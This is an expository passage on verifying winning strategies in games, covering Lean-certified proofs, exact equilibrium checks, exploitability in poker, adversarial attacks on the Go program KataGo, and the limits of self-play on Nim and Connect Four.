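An ordinary checker may have a bug. In a proof assistant, a user can write the checker, prove that it accepts only winning strategies, and then run it on a particular strategy. A small program called the kernel verifies each step of the proof.

Reid (2026), in *The Square Achievement Game on N × N Boards*, used Lean 4 to solve a game in which two players take turns claiming cells, and the first to hold the four corners of an upright square of any size wins. Reid proved that the first player can force a win on an n × n board exactly when n is at least 5. On every board 6 × 6 or larger, the first player can win by following a single rule.

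The proof starts by defining what it means to win. The first player can win from a position if there is a legal move for which one of the following holds:

- The move completes a square.
- The move leaves at least one reply, no reply completes a square for the second player, and the first player can win after every reply.

A derivation is a proof built from these two clauses. It must contain one move for the first player at each turn and continue after every reply, so it is a solution tree. A drawn game has no derivation. A second definition, WinsWith, also requires each of the first player's moves to come from a given strategy. Proving WinsWith therefore shows that this strategy wins, not just that some winning strategy exists, which is all the first definition shows.

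The basic checker makes the strategy's move, tests it, and then calls itself after every reply. Reid proves the checker sound by induction on these calls, since each successful test establishes one of the conditions in the definition. The proof doesn't depend on how the strategy chooses its moves, so it would cover any strategy that Lean can run, including the lookup table Reid uses for the 5 × 5 board.

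For larger boards, Reid uses a faster checker. After the opponent's second reply, every move chosen by the rule either wins or threatens to complete a square on the next turn, so the checker can skip replies that don't block the threat. This is safe only if the strategy always completes a square when it can and the opponent has no threat. Reid proves that the rule meets the first condition, and the checker tests the second after each move. The opponent then has only two free choices, which gives 1,155 pairs of replies on the 6 × 6 board and 82,368 on the 17 × 17 board. Checking the 17 × 17 board took 72 seconds.

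A program cannot check infinitely many boards one at a time. But the rule plays only in a 6 × 6 corner and reads only the surrounding 17 × 17 area, apart from one cell that it calculates from the opponent's first two replies. An opposing stone outside that area can matter only by forming a square with the other free reply and a block on this cell, but the rule never forces a block there. Reid uses this to prove that every game on a larger board corresponds to one on a 23 × 23 board. Checking that board took 499 seconds, and checking 176 special cases took another 0.34 seconds.

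The kernel checks the soundness proofs, but Lean runs the checkers as compiled code, using a command called native_decide. The final theorems therefore depend on:

- Lean's three standard axioms, which state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that related elements become equal in a quotient.
- An additional axiom for each compiled run, which accepts its result as correct.

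Anyone who accepts the theorems has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime as well as its kernel. They also have to agree that the few dozen lines defining the game describe the right game. They don't have to trust Reid's Python programs, which helped find the rule. Errors in search programs are a real risk. An earlier program for the same game had one in 2011, which its author corrected the following year.

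*The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (Guan, 2026) covers a family of boards without generalising from one large board to all the others. Two players claim cells on an n × n grid, and the winner is whoever first owns n cells with no two in the same row or column. Žarko Ranđelović had proved that the player who moves first can win for every n from 4 upwards. Guan gives a fixed rule for winning within 2n + 3 plies.

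The invariant is that the opponent has no stone in any cell whose row and column both lack a first-player stone. If the opponent plays in such a cell, the first player restores the invariant by replying in the same row. After n − 1 moves, only one row and one column lack a first-player stone, and the first player threatens to win by playing where they cross. The opponent has to block this threat and then another, after which the first player makes two threats at once.

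This argument treats n as a variable, so the proof requires no computation for particular boards. Guan also followed every legal defence on three of them:

| Board | Complete games | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4,875 | 0.3 s |
| 5 × 5 | 485,760 | 23 s |
| 6 × 6 | 75,799,185 | 95 min |

The program also tested the proof's intermediate claims in every position, so a false claim would have produced a specific counterexample. The running times show how quickly exhaustive checking becomes impractical when the program follows whole games. Guan wrote the Lean version of the proof with help from Aristotle, an automated theorem prover. Lean's kernel checks every step regardless of who wrote it, so this help doesn't weaken the result, but a person still has to confirm that the formal theorem states the intended claim.

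### Repairing a strategy and checking it again

A failed check usually provides a counterexample, which someone can use to repair the strategy:

1. Follow the losing line and find the last position in which the player could still have forced a win.
2. Change the strategy's move there.
3. Run the entire check again, because the new move may lead to positions that the previous check never reached.
4. Repeat until the check finds no counterexample.

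The error may come long before the loss. In the stick table with an error at 20, the second player then faces 18 sticks and loses whatever happens next, so changing any later move would not help.

Suppose the entries for 20 and 17 are both wrong. A tester playing first wins by exploiting the error at 20. When the tester corrects that entry and replays the same opening moves, the second player wins. But the first player can still reach 17 and win from there, so the second player still doesn't have a winning strategy, which must work against every line of play. Berzack and Katz's permanent tests for their Connect Four program have the same limitation, since they show only that old failures have not returned.

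Reid's rule covers every reply by changing its second move when the usual one fails. The usual move is to the cell (3, 2), counting rows and columns from zero. For each first reply in the 6 × 6 corner, Reid tried four second moves in a fixed order, looking for one that beats every second reply. Seven first replies needed a move other than (3, 2). A sketch that Sirgedas posted in 2010 used the same winning shape but worked out only three of the nine essentially different first replies on the 7 × 7 board.

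In a finite game that the player can win, the loop of checking and repairing is certain to end if every repair uses a move that a solver has proved to win and, where positions can repeat, to bring the win closer. Each such repair permanently corrects one position. Adding a new general rule doesn't guarantee that the loop ends, because the rule can fix one position and break others.

### Certifying a strategy that randomises

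If both players move at the same time, the best strategy may have to randomise. It then guarantees an average result instead of a win in every game. In a zero-sum game with few possible moves, a checker can still confirm this guarantee exactly.

Let M_ij be the player's result when the player chooses move i and the opponent chooses move j, and let x_i be the probability that the strategy chooses i. The strategy guarantees an average of at least v if

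Σ x_i M_ij ≥ v for every opposing move j,

where the sum is over i. There is no need to check opponents who randomise, because their result is an average of the results for single moves. To show that no strategy can guarantee more than v, one needs probabilities y_j for the opponent such that Σ M_ij y_j ≤ v for every i, where the sum is over j. Together, x and y form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy.

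Take rock-paper-scissors, but let a win with rock score 2 points instead of 1. An equilibrium strategy is to play rock with probability 1/4, paper with 1/2 and scissors with 1/4. Three sums confirm that it breaks even:

| Opponent plays | Average result |
|---|---|
| Rock | 0 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 0 |
| Paper | −1 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 = 0 |
| Scissors | 2 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/4 = 0 |

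The game is symmetric, so the same probabilities work for the opponent. A numerical program might return 0.2499999, 0.5000001 and 0.25 instead. With these probabilities, the player loses 0.0000003 points on average against scissors, so an exact check rejects the claim that the strategy breaks even. Fractions avoid this problem, and with them a small difference can't be a rounding error.

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) applies this approach to choosing a deck in the Pokémon Trading Card Game, using tournament win rates for every pairing of 14 deck types. A Python program proposed a probability for choosing each type, and Lean checked with exact fractions that neither player could do better by switching. The result doesn't depend on the Python program being correct, because Lean would reject a wrong proposal.

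Ties count as a third of a win in the original data, so the two decks' win rates in a pairing don't add up to 100 per cent. Ramos and Soria certified one equilibrium for these data and another for an adjusted table in which the rates do add up. The most popular deck, with 15.5 per cent of the field, has probability zero in both. Against the second equilibrium, it wins 45.96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the decks that equilibrium uses. They also report that the adjusted table has only one symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players use the same probabilities), but that claim comes from a Python search, not from Lean.

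This method requires a complete list of the opponent's options. If that list is too long to examine, a tester may have to settle for an approximate best response.

### What a correct check can miss

A checker can work correctly and still miss errors in the description of the game. In *Concise QBF Encodings for Games on a Grid*, Shaik and van de Pol (2023) translate board games into quantified Boolean formulas and point out that errors can enter when someone models the game, when a program encodes it and when the solver runs. Checking the certificate can reveal only the solver's errors.

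A person plays against the certificate, which contains the winner's Skolem functions. The person enters a move for White, and a SAT solver uses the certificate to calculate Black's reply and the contents of the board. The program displays the board after every move, so an encoding error that makes a piece vanish or land on the wrong square is easy to see. It also identifies illegal moves by White and confirms at the end that Black has met the winning condition.

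Testing a strategy by hand can expose errors but can't prove that there are none, because a person can try only a few lines of play. Solvers that produce certificates are several orders of magnitude slower than those that don't, and the certificates can become very large even for short games.

Janičić and colleagues use proof to guard against wrong rules. Their simplified version of the endgame assumes that only the white king can stand between the rook and the black king, which is true with three pieces on the board but not in chess generally. In Isabelle, they also define the general rules for chess without pawns or castling, and state that legal positions, legal moves and checkmates must match in the two versions. They could justify this link only informally with the C program and the SAT-based solver. They leave out the draw rules for repetition and for 50 moves without progress, which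 is harmless because the strategy never repeats a position and mates within 33 moves.

Errors can also occur when a program converts the board into the strategy's inputs. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong uses numbers such as the ball's position, which another program extracts from the screen. If that program gets the position wrong, the tree can lose even if everything proved about it is true. Reid's rule could fail in a similar way, because it looks for threats with its own scan of part of the board. To rule this out, Reid proves that the scan finds the same winning cells as the checker whenever the first player's stones are in the 6 × 6 corner. Without such a proof, the checker should start from complete positions and use the same extraction code as the player.

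A check that stops at an endgame database inherits any errors in the database, just as a solver's proof does, and a check that uses compiled code depends on the compiler. Of the 2,627 theorems in Ramos and Soria's project, the kernel fully checks 2,482. The other 145, including those that certify the equilibria, use native_decide, which relies on compiled code. A single compiler bug that affects fractions could invalidate all 145. Ramos and Soria believe they could rewrite these computations for the kernel, but this would take a lot of work and the checks would run much more slowly.

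Input data can be a bigger problem than the compiler. Lean caught 14 bugs during the project, and 11 of them were incorrectly copied win rates. It detected these because they made a claimed inequality false, so it would have missed a wrong number that left every inequality true. Lean also cannot establish that the tournament results are representative. When Ramos and Soria varied the win rates within their margins of error 10,000 times, the equilibrium contained the same set of decks as the original in only 2.1 per cent of cases. The most popular deck still had probability zero in 77.9 per cent of cases.

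## Searching for an opponent that beats the agent

Fully checking a network that plays Go is infeasible, but a tester can search for an opponent that beats it.

### Best response and exploitability

The best response to a fixed strategy is the opposing strategy that does most damage to it. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, use it to define exploitability exactly for two-player zero-sum games. In slightly simpler notation, the formula is

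ε(σ) = v − min u(σ, τ).

Here v is the value of the game to the player under perfect play, and u(σ, τ) is the player's average result when using strategy σ against an opponent using τ. The minimum is over every opposing strategy τ. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Suppose a player of ordinary rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1:

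| Opponent always plays | Player's average result |
|---|---|
| Rock | 0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/4 = 0 |
| Paper | −1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 = −1/4 |
| Scissors | 1 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/4 = 1/4 |

The best response is to play paper every time. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0 − (−1/4) = 1/4. Always playing paper works only against players who choose rock too often, and an opponent who always plays scissors beats it in every game.

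In a game that the player can win, with wins worth 1 and losses −1, a winning strategy has an exploitability of 0. If a strategy always makes the same move in the same position and some opponent can beat it, its exploitability is 2, the maximum. All three faulty tables for the game of 21 sticks therefore score 2, although one wins 99.6 per cent of its games against random play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

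### Exact and trained opponents

An exact best response gives a guarantee because the minimum covers every opponent. The calculation above shows that no opponent can win more than a quarter of a point per game on average from the rock-heavy player. When the whole game is available as an explicit model, verification tools can compute guarantees of this kind. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends these guarantees to games whose probabilities are known only to within an interval.

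For larger games, a tester can train an attacker to beat the agent. With the agent's strategy fixed, its moves become part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. But the attacker is only one of the opponents that the minimum covers, so its winnings give only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, and the true figure may be much higher. For example, an attacker that plays paper 60 per cent of the time and rock otherwise wins 0.15 points per game from the rock-heavy player, and one that plays only rock finds no weakness.

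Timbers and colleagues measured how much of a player's weakness trained attackers miss, using games where the exact amount was known. In two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, neural-network attackers found between 86 and 97 per cent of the weakness. In a much larger poker game with a restricted set of bets, their attacker found 99 per cent of the weakness of a player who acts at random, but only 69 per cent for a player who always calls. An older method that relies on a poker rule of thumb found 65 per cent for the random player and 99 per cent for the caller. Without the exact amounts, a tester could not have known which attacker was missing about a third of the weakness.

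### Heads-up limit hold'em

Researchers have managed to calculate exact best responses in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The obvious method visits every state of the game once, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues found a faster way:

1. Go through the public states of the game, which consist of the bets and the shared cards that any onlooker can see.
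2. Carry along the probability that the strategy under test would reach each public state with each possible hand.
3. Where the game ends, calculate the average result for each hand the exploiting player might hold, using these probabilities.
4. Work backwards. Where the exploiting player acts, choose the best action for each of that player's hands. Elsewhere, add up the results.

The exploiting player knows the agent's whole strategy but not its cards, so it has to choose the same action in all situations it can't tell apart. Further shortcuts, such as treating equivalent suits as the same, reduced the calculation to 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

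This gave the first exact figures for programs that had played in competitions. Results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. A professional aims to win at least 50, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the 2010 competition, beat one version of a rival called Hyperborean by 3. But against their best responses, Rockhopper lost 300 and that version of Hyperborean lost 135.

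In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that the game was "essentially weakly solved". Their program played both sides and went through the entire game repeatedly, shifting its strategy towards actions that would have done better so far. It made 1,579 passes in 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers. The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, which is the average amount it would lose to the strongest possible opponent.

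The word "essentially" has a precise meaning here. Imagine someone who knows the best response and plays it without error for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 games an hour. That makes about 61.3 million games. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck can hide an average advantage of up to

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per game.

The factor 1.64 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. On this basis, Bowling and colleagues set the threshold for a solution at one thousandth of a big blind. The strategy loses less than this, so even the opponent that best exploits it would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of not being ahead after a lifetime of play.

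The same calculation puts close bounds on the value of the game. The strategy guarantees the dealer at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per game, and as the other player it concedes at most 89.7, so the value lies between the two. Half the gap, about 1 thousandth, is the exploitability averaged over both seats, so a tester can calculate exploitability without knowing v. The team tested the best-response program on small games and compared its results for simple strategies with independent calculations.

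With a nearly perfect strategy available, researchers could also test how much an excellent opponent reveals about an agent. Bowling and colleagues (2017), in an extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, played the strategy, now named Cepheus, against older programs for a million pairs of games each:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to its best response |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
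| Hyperborean, 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version of Polaris, but was almost twice as exploitable as Polaris. Cepheus plays to avoid losing to anyone, not to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes, so results against a strong opponent can be a poor measure of how exploitable an agent is.

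### The attack on KataGo

Nobody can calculate an exact best response to a Go program on the full board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), first posted in 2022, describes an attack on KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move.

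The attackers had what the researchers call gray-box access. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they could not read its parameters. During games they could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo's strategy stayed fixed while they trained:

1. The attacker starts with a random network, which encourages it to explore unusual play.
2. It plays against an early, weak version of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
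3. When it looks ahead, it uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo, and eventually to versions that search more.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game. The attacker won because, under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use, a few stray attacking stones prevented KataGo's largest area from counting as territory.

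Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers repeated the training and got a second attacker, which leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning at over 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

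| KataGo's search per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The last two rows are less precise because each is based on 50 games.

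The second attacker was trained with 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, which shows that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by being a better Go player. Its wins still count against KataGo having a winning strategy, because a winning strategy has to beat weak players as well as strong ones.

People can also carry out the plan. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's game records. Playing without a computer's help on the public server KGS, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the plan against several other Go programs. It transferred better through people who understood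 it than through the attacking program, which had trained only on KataGo and won just 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and in one test it lost all 50 games. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it then won 47 per cent of its games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the ring attack.

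In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which a version of KataGo trained against the latest attacker, then an attacker trained against the improved program. Finally, they built a program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from local patterns.

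| Defended program | Attack | Program's search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

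In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it will capture one in return. The superko rule forbids the recapture, and the attacker revives a dead group. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

After nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The separate attacker had never played against the intermediate versions and used less than 5 per cent of the program's computing budget, but it found another form of the ring attack. To a person, the variations differ only subtly and are no harder to defend against, but the program did not generalise from one to the next. The vision transformer also lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. This rules out the convolutional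 design as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead.

All three defences increased the computing needed for an attack, and defending against any one fixed attacker took little computing. The difficulty was finding enough different attacks to train on. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for more efficient ways to produce varied attackers, or changing the training method.

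*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an attacker. It uses a quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of a single best one. The work describes this method as faster than the attack on KataGo and applicable to agents of any design.

A bad situation refutes a winning strategy only if an opponent can bring it about from the start. Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to another attack on KataGo, by Lan and colleagues (2022), who added two moves to the board and found that KataGo then played poorly. The added moves implied that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move, and an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win.

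### What failed attacks are worth

A single legal game that the agent loses disproves the claim that it has a winning strategy, and anyone can check the loss by replaying the moves. The claim has to specify which side the agent plays. Under Go rules that exclude draws and endless games, one side has a winning strategy, but nobody knows which side on the full board. So an agent that has lost a game with each colour must have made a mistake in at least one of them. If the claim concerns an average result, as in poker, the opponent has to win over enough games to rule out luck.

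Failed attacks don't prove that an agent is unbeatable. The first attacker lost 1,000 straight games to the repaired KataGo, which puts its chance of winning a game below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That limit applies only to that attacker, and the next one won every game against the same program playing without search. KataGo had also been public since 2019 and was used by many enthusiasts and professionals, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

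An attack may also fail because the attacker's training went badly. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively badly against the programs they trained on. A tester who stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that the defence was working. But the ninth attacker also beat all the earlier versions of the program, so Tseng and colleagues think the three attackers had got stuck during training.

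Timbers and colleagues argue that the effort an attack takes is still useful evidence. The strong chess program and the one that always resigns have the same exploitability, but an attacker needs more training to beat the strong one. Tseng and colleagues adopt this as one of their definitions of robustness, and by this measure the defences did help. The separate attacker's win rate against the nine-round program fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at higher visits.

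Such evidence is meaningful only if the report gives the attacker's access to the agent, its training method and starting point, the computing it used, the amount of search on each side, and the number of games. The report should also include failed attacks. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the effort needed to beat the agent, because someone may find an easier method. Finding an attack can also take far more effort than using it. The ring attack took the equivalent of more than 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics card to find, and Pelrine then played it by hand.

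The measured effort also depends on where the attacker starts. The attacker from the ninth round, which had built on all the previous rounds, won 42 per cent of its games against the nine-round program at 65,536 visits. The same program looks fairly safe at 4,096 visits if it is judged only by the separate attacker.

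## Why a trained agent may hold no complete strategy to extract

A trained agent chooses a move in every position it meets, so it always has some strategy. The attacks on Go programs show that this strategy can lose even when the agent is much stronger than any human player. Extraction copies what the agent does, so it can't recover a winning strategy the agent doesn't have.

Four problems can prevent someone from extracting a complete winning strategy from a trained agent. Training may never reach some positions that a hostile opponent can force. The winning rule may be hard for a neural network to learn. Much of the agent's strength may come from the search it runs during play, in which case its network alone plays a different and weaker strategy. Finally, the game may have no winning strategy compact enough for a network to store or a person to read.

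Most of the evidence comes from programs modelled on AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, shogi and Go by self-play. AlphaZero's network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to choose a move. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search ranked highest and the results of the finished games.

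### Positions that training misses

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, while an expert finds an optimal move in every legal position. These levels roughly correspond to weak and strong solutions of the game.

Their example comes from Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one pile and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one pile of two counters and 100 piles of one, the first player wins by taking both counters from the larger pile. Every later move removes a single counter, so the opponent takes the first of the remaining 100 and the first player takes the last. An agent that memorises this opening has a complete winning strategy from this position. If it faces a pile of two and 57 single counters, it should take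 only one counter from the larger pile, but it may never have played a game that required it to learn this.

A mistake in an unusual position therefore matters only if an opponent can reach that position against the agent's own moves. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) show how hard it is to tell from samples whether an opponent can do so. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on Chomp and Connect Four and compared their moves with those of perfect solvers. One version also learned from the solver's best moves. In 60 games against itself on a 10-by-11 Chomp bar, this version chose a winning bite in all 793 positions where one existed, but it found one in only 29 of 35 positions produced by random legal moves.

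The six failures don't show that an opponent can beat the agent, because its own play may avoid those positions. The 60 perfect games don't show that it always wins either, because its opponent in self-play is a copy of itself and makes only the replies that the same network tends to choose. On the 9 × 10 bar, by contrast, the agent was right in all 34 random positions that had a winning bite, but 26 of its 60 games contained a mistake.

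A checker that follows every reply could settle the question for these boards, because a 10 × 11 bar can take only 352,716 shapes, counting the empty one.

### The exclusive-or rule in Nim

Nim is a good test of whether self-play can learn an exact rule, because Charles Bouton published its complete strategy in 1901. The rule is to write the size of each pile in binary and count the 1s in each column. The exclusive-or of the pile sizes has a 1 in each column with an odd count and a 0 in the rest. The player to move is in a losing position exactly when every count is even.

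Suppose the piles contain 3, 5 and 6 counters and the opponent is to move:

| | Before the opponent's move | After the opponent's move | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile 1 | 3 = 011 | 3 = 011 | 2 = 010 |
| Pile 2 | 5 = 101 | 4 = 100 | 4 = 100 |
| Pile 3 | 6 = 110 | 6 = 110 | 6 = 110 |
| Exclusive-or | 000 | 001 | 000 |

The opponent takes one counter from the pile of five, which makes the last column odd. To make it even again, the player has to flip the last digit of one pile. Only the pile of three gets smaller when its last digit flips, so the player takes one counter from it.

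The player can always find a suitable pile by picking one with a 1 in the leftmost odd column. Flipping this pile's digits in all the odd columns makes it smaller, so the move is legal. The opponent can't keep all the columns even, because any move changes at least one digit of a single pile. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps making all the columns even takes the last counter.

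### Why self-play has trouble learning it

To follow the rule, a network has to work out the parity (odd or even) of each column. Zhou and Riis point out that parity gives a learner no partial clues. Half of a chess or Go board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but hiding even a small part of a Nim position can remove all information about who is winning.

An AlphaZero-style agent trained on Nim boards of increasing size became proficient only on boards with fewer than ten piles, far below the 50 or more that the researchers say one might have expected. On larger boards, the network was no better than random guessing at proposing good moves or predicting the winner. Changing the training settings made little difference.

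Self-play also produces wrong training data. When a player in a winning position makes a mistake and loses, the final result labels the earlier position as lost. In Connect Four games between copies of their trained agent, Kong and colleagues found 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, yet that player won from 117 of them (14 per cent). Learning parity is especially sensitive to such errors. Zhou and Riis report that in their earlier experiments, even a modest share of wrong labels could leave a network doing no better than guessing.

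None of this means that a neural network can't represent the rule. Garrido Merchán had a language model write the weights of a network for three piles of up to seven counters. The network has 4,323 parameters and plays correctly in all 512 positions. It computes the exclusive-or of two binary digits a and b as

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If both digits are 1, for instance, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. For boards of this size, then, the difficulty lies in finding the weights by self-play.

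Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, studies networks with a fixed number of layers, and with weights and thresholds from a fixed, bounded list, as the number of piles grows without limit. In such a network, a small number of active inputs is always enough to switch a neuron on, so "and", "or" and "not" gates can imitate each neuron with few gates. The whole network is then equivalent to a circuit with a fixed number of layers, the kind that has difficulty with the parity formulas.

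To connect this with Nim, Riis uses positions with one pile of two and any number of single counters. Each has exactly one winning move, which is to take both counters from the pile of two if the number of singles is even and one of them if it is odd. Anything that always finds this move must compute the parity of the number of singles. Networks of the restricted type can therefore play perfectly on all board sizes only if their size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input.

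The theorem does not cover the floating-point networks that people normally train, and it sets no limit for any particular board. It concerns play in every position, so it does not rule out a winning strategy from a given start. For example, a champion that starts with 100 single counters and a pile of two needs only its memorised opening to win.

### Riis's remedies

The simplest way to avoid the barrier is to show the network the previous board as well as the current one. If the player has just made all the columns even and the opponent then changes one pile, the exclusive-or (⊕) of that pile's old and new sizes gives the odd columns, so the network never has to count across the whole board. In the example, changing 5 to 4 gives 101 ⊕ 100 = 001. The player then looks for a move that makes the same change in another pile, and 3 to 2 does, since 011 ⊕ 010 = 001.

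This works only once the columns are even. With a single pile of two counters, the first player can win at once by taking both. But a player who only matches changes has nothing to match on the first move. If that player falls back on taking one counter, the opponent takes the other and wins.

Riis gives two further constructions that work from any position but need more steps per move. The first gets the missing information from simulated games. For example, if both players always take a single counter, the winner shows whether the total number of counters is odd, which is the last binary digit of the exclusive-or. Other fixed ways of playing show the remaining digits. The second construction reads the piles one at a time and keeps a running exclusive-or in memory.

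In an experiment with 20 piles of up to 15 counters, Riis trained networks on a million examples of the correct reply. The network given two boards as input learned to restore the even columns, while the network given one had low accuracy. Because the examples were labelled, the result doesn't show that a network would learn the method through self-play.

The remedy may also be specific to Nim. When Kong and colleagues gave their Chomp agent the three most recent boards, its share of correct moves fell from 61 to 48 per cent on the 9 × 10 bar and stayed about the same on the 10 × 11 bar. They suggest that comparing two boards does not reveal a simple rule for the reply because a bite in Chomp can change many rows at once.

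### How close self-play comes to perfect play

Self-play does better in Connect Four than in Nim. Connect Four has no known dependence on whole-board parity as strict as Nim's. The agent that Kong and colleagues trained without a solver's help matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves (78.5 per cent) in 60 games, and on 33 of 56 (58.9 per cent) in positions from random play.

Every game had at least one mismatch, and the first came on average 0.87 plies after the opening move. The solver's scores distinguish fast wins from slow ones, so if a match requires the fastest win, some mismatches may only have delayed the win. A wrong opening is more serious, because the first player can force a win only by starting in the centre column. Adding the solver's moves to the training raised the match rate to 84.9 per cent and delayed the first mismatch to 5.28 plies after the opening, but every game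 still had a mismatch.

On the two rectangular Chomp bars, the agent trained without help made a losing bite on the first move of every game. It played reliably only near the end, when few squares were left. So in both games, the agents failed mostly in positions where a move's consequences were many moves away.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) reports more encouraging results for self-play. Its agent learns only to estimate the value of a position. AlphaZero learns these values from the final results of games, but this agent trains its estimate for each position towards the best value reachable in one move, according to its current estimates. This approximates the rule that defines perfect play. During training, the agent also makes a random move 30 per cent of the time, which takes it to more varied positions.

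In both Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex, this method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero did with any of the five search budgets tested. All 20 training runs in each game were stable. To choose a move, the agent compares the values of the positions one move ahead, which takes at most seven network evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for the largest AlphaZero search.

Boige and colleagues then played the agents against perfect solvers from 406 Connect Four openings and 128 Hex openings. They counted an error whenever an agent got a worse result than the opening allowed. The new agent made errors about as often as the strongest AlphaZero versions in Connect Four and less often than every AlphaZero version in Hex. In direct matches against AlphaZero with the largest search, the new agent scored −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex, on a scale from −1 to 1.

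They also grouped Connect Four positions by the stage of the game and the number of moves remaining. The new agent's estimates were at least as accurate as AlphaZero's in every group, including openings with at least 28 moves remaining. So the early failures that Kong and colleagues found are partly due to the training method. But the two studies used different networks and tests, so their numbers are not comparable.

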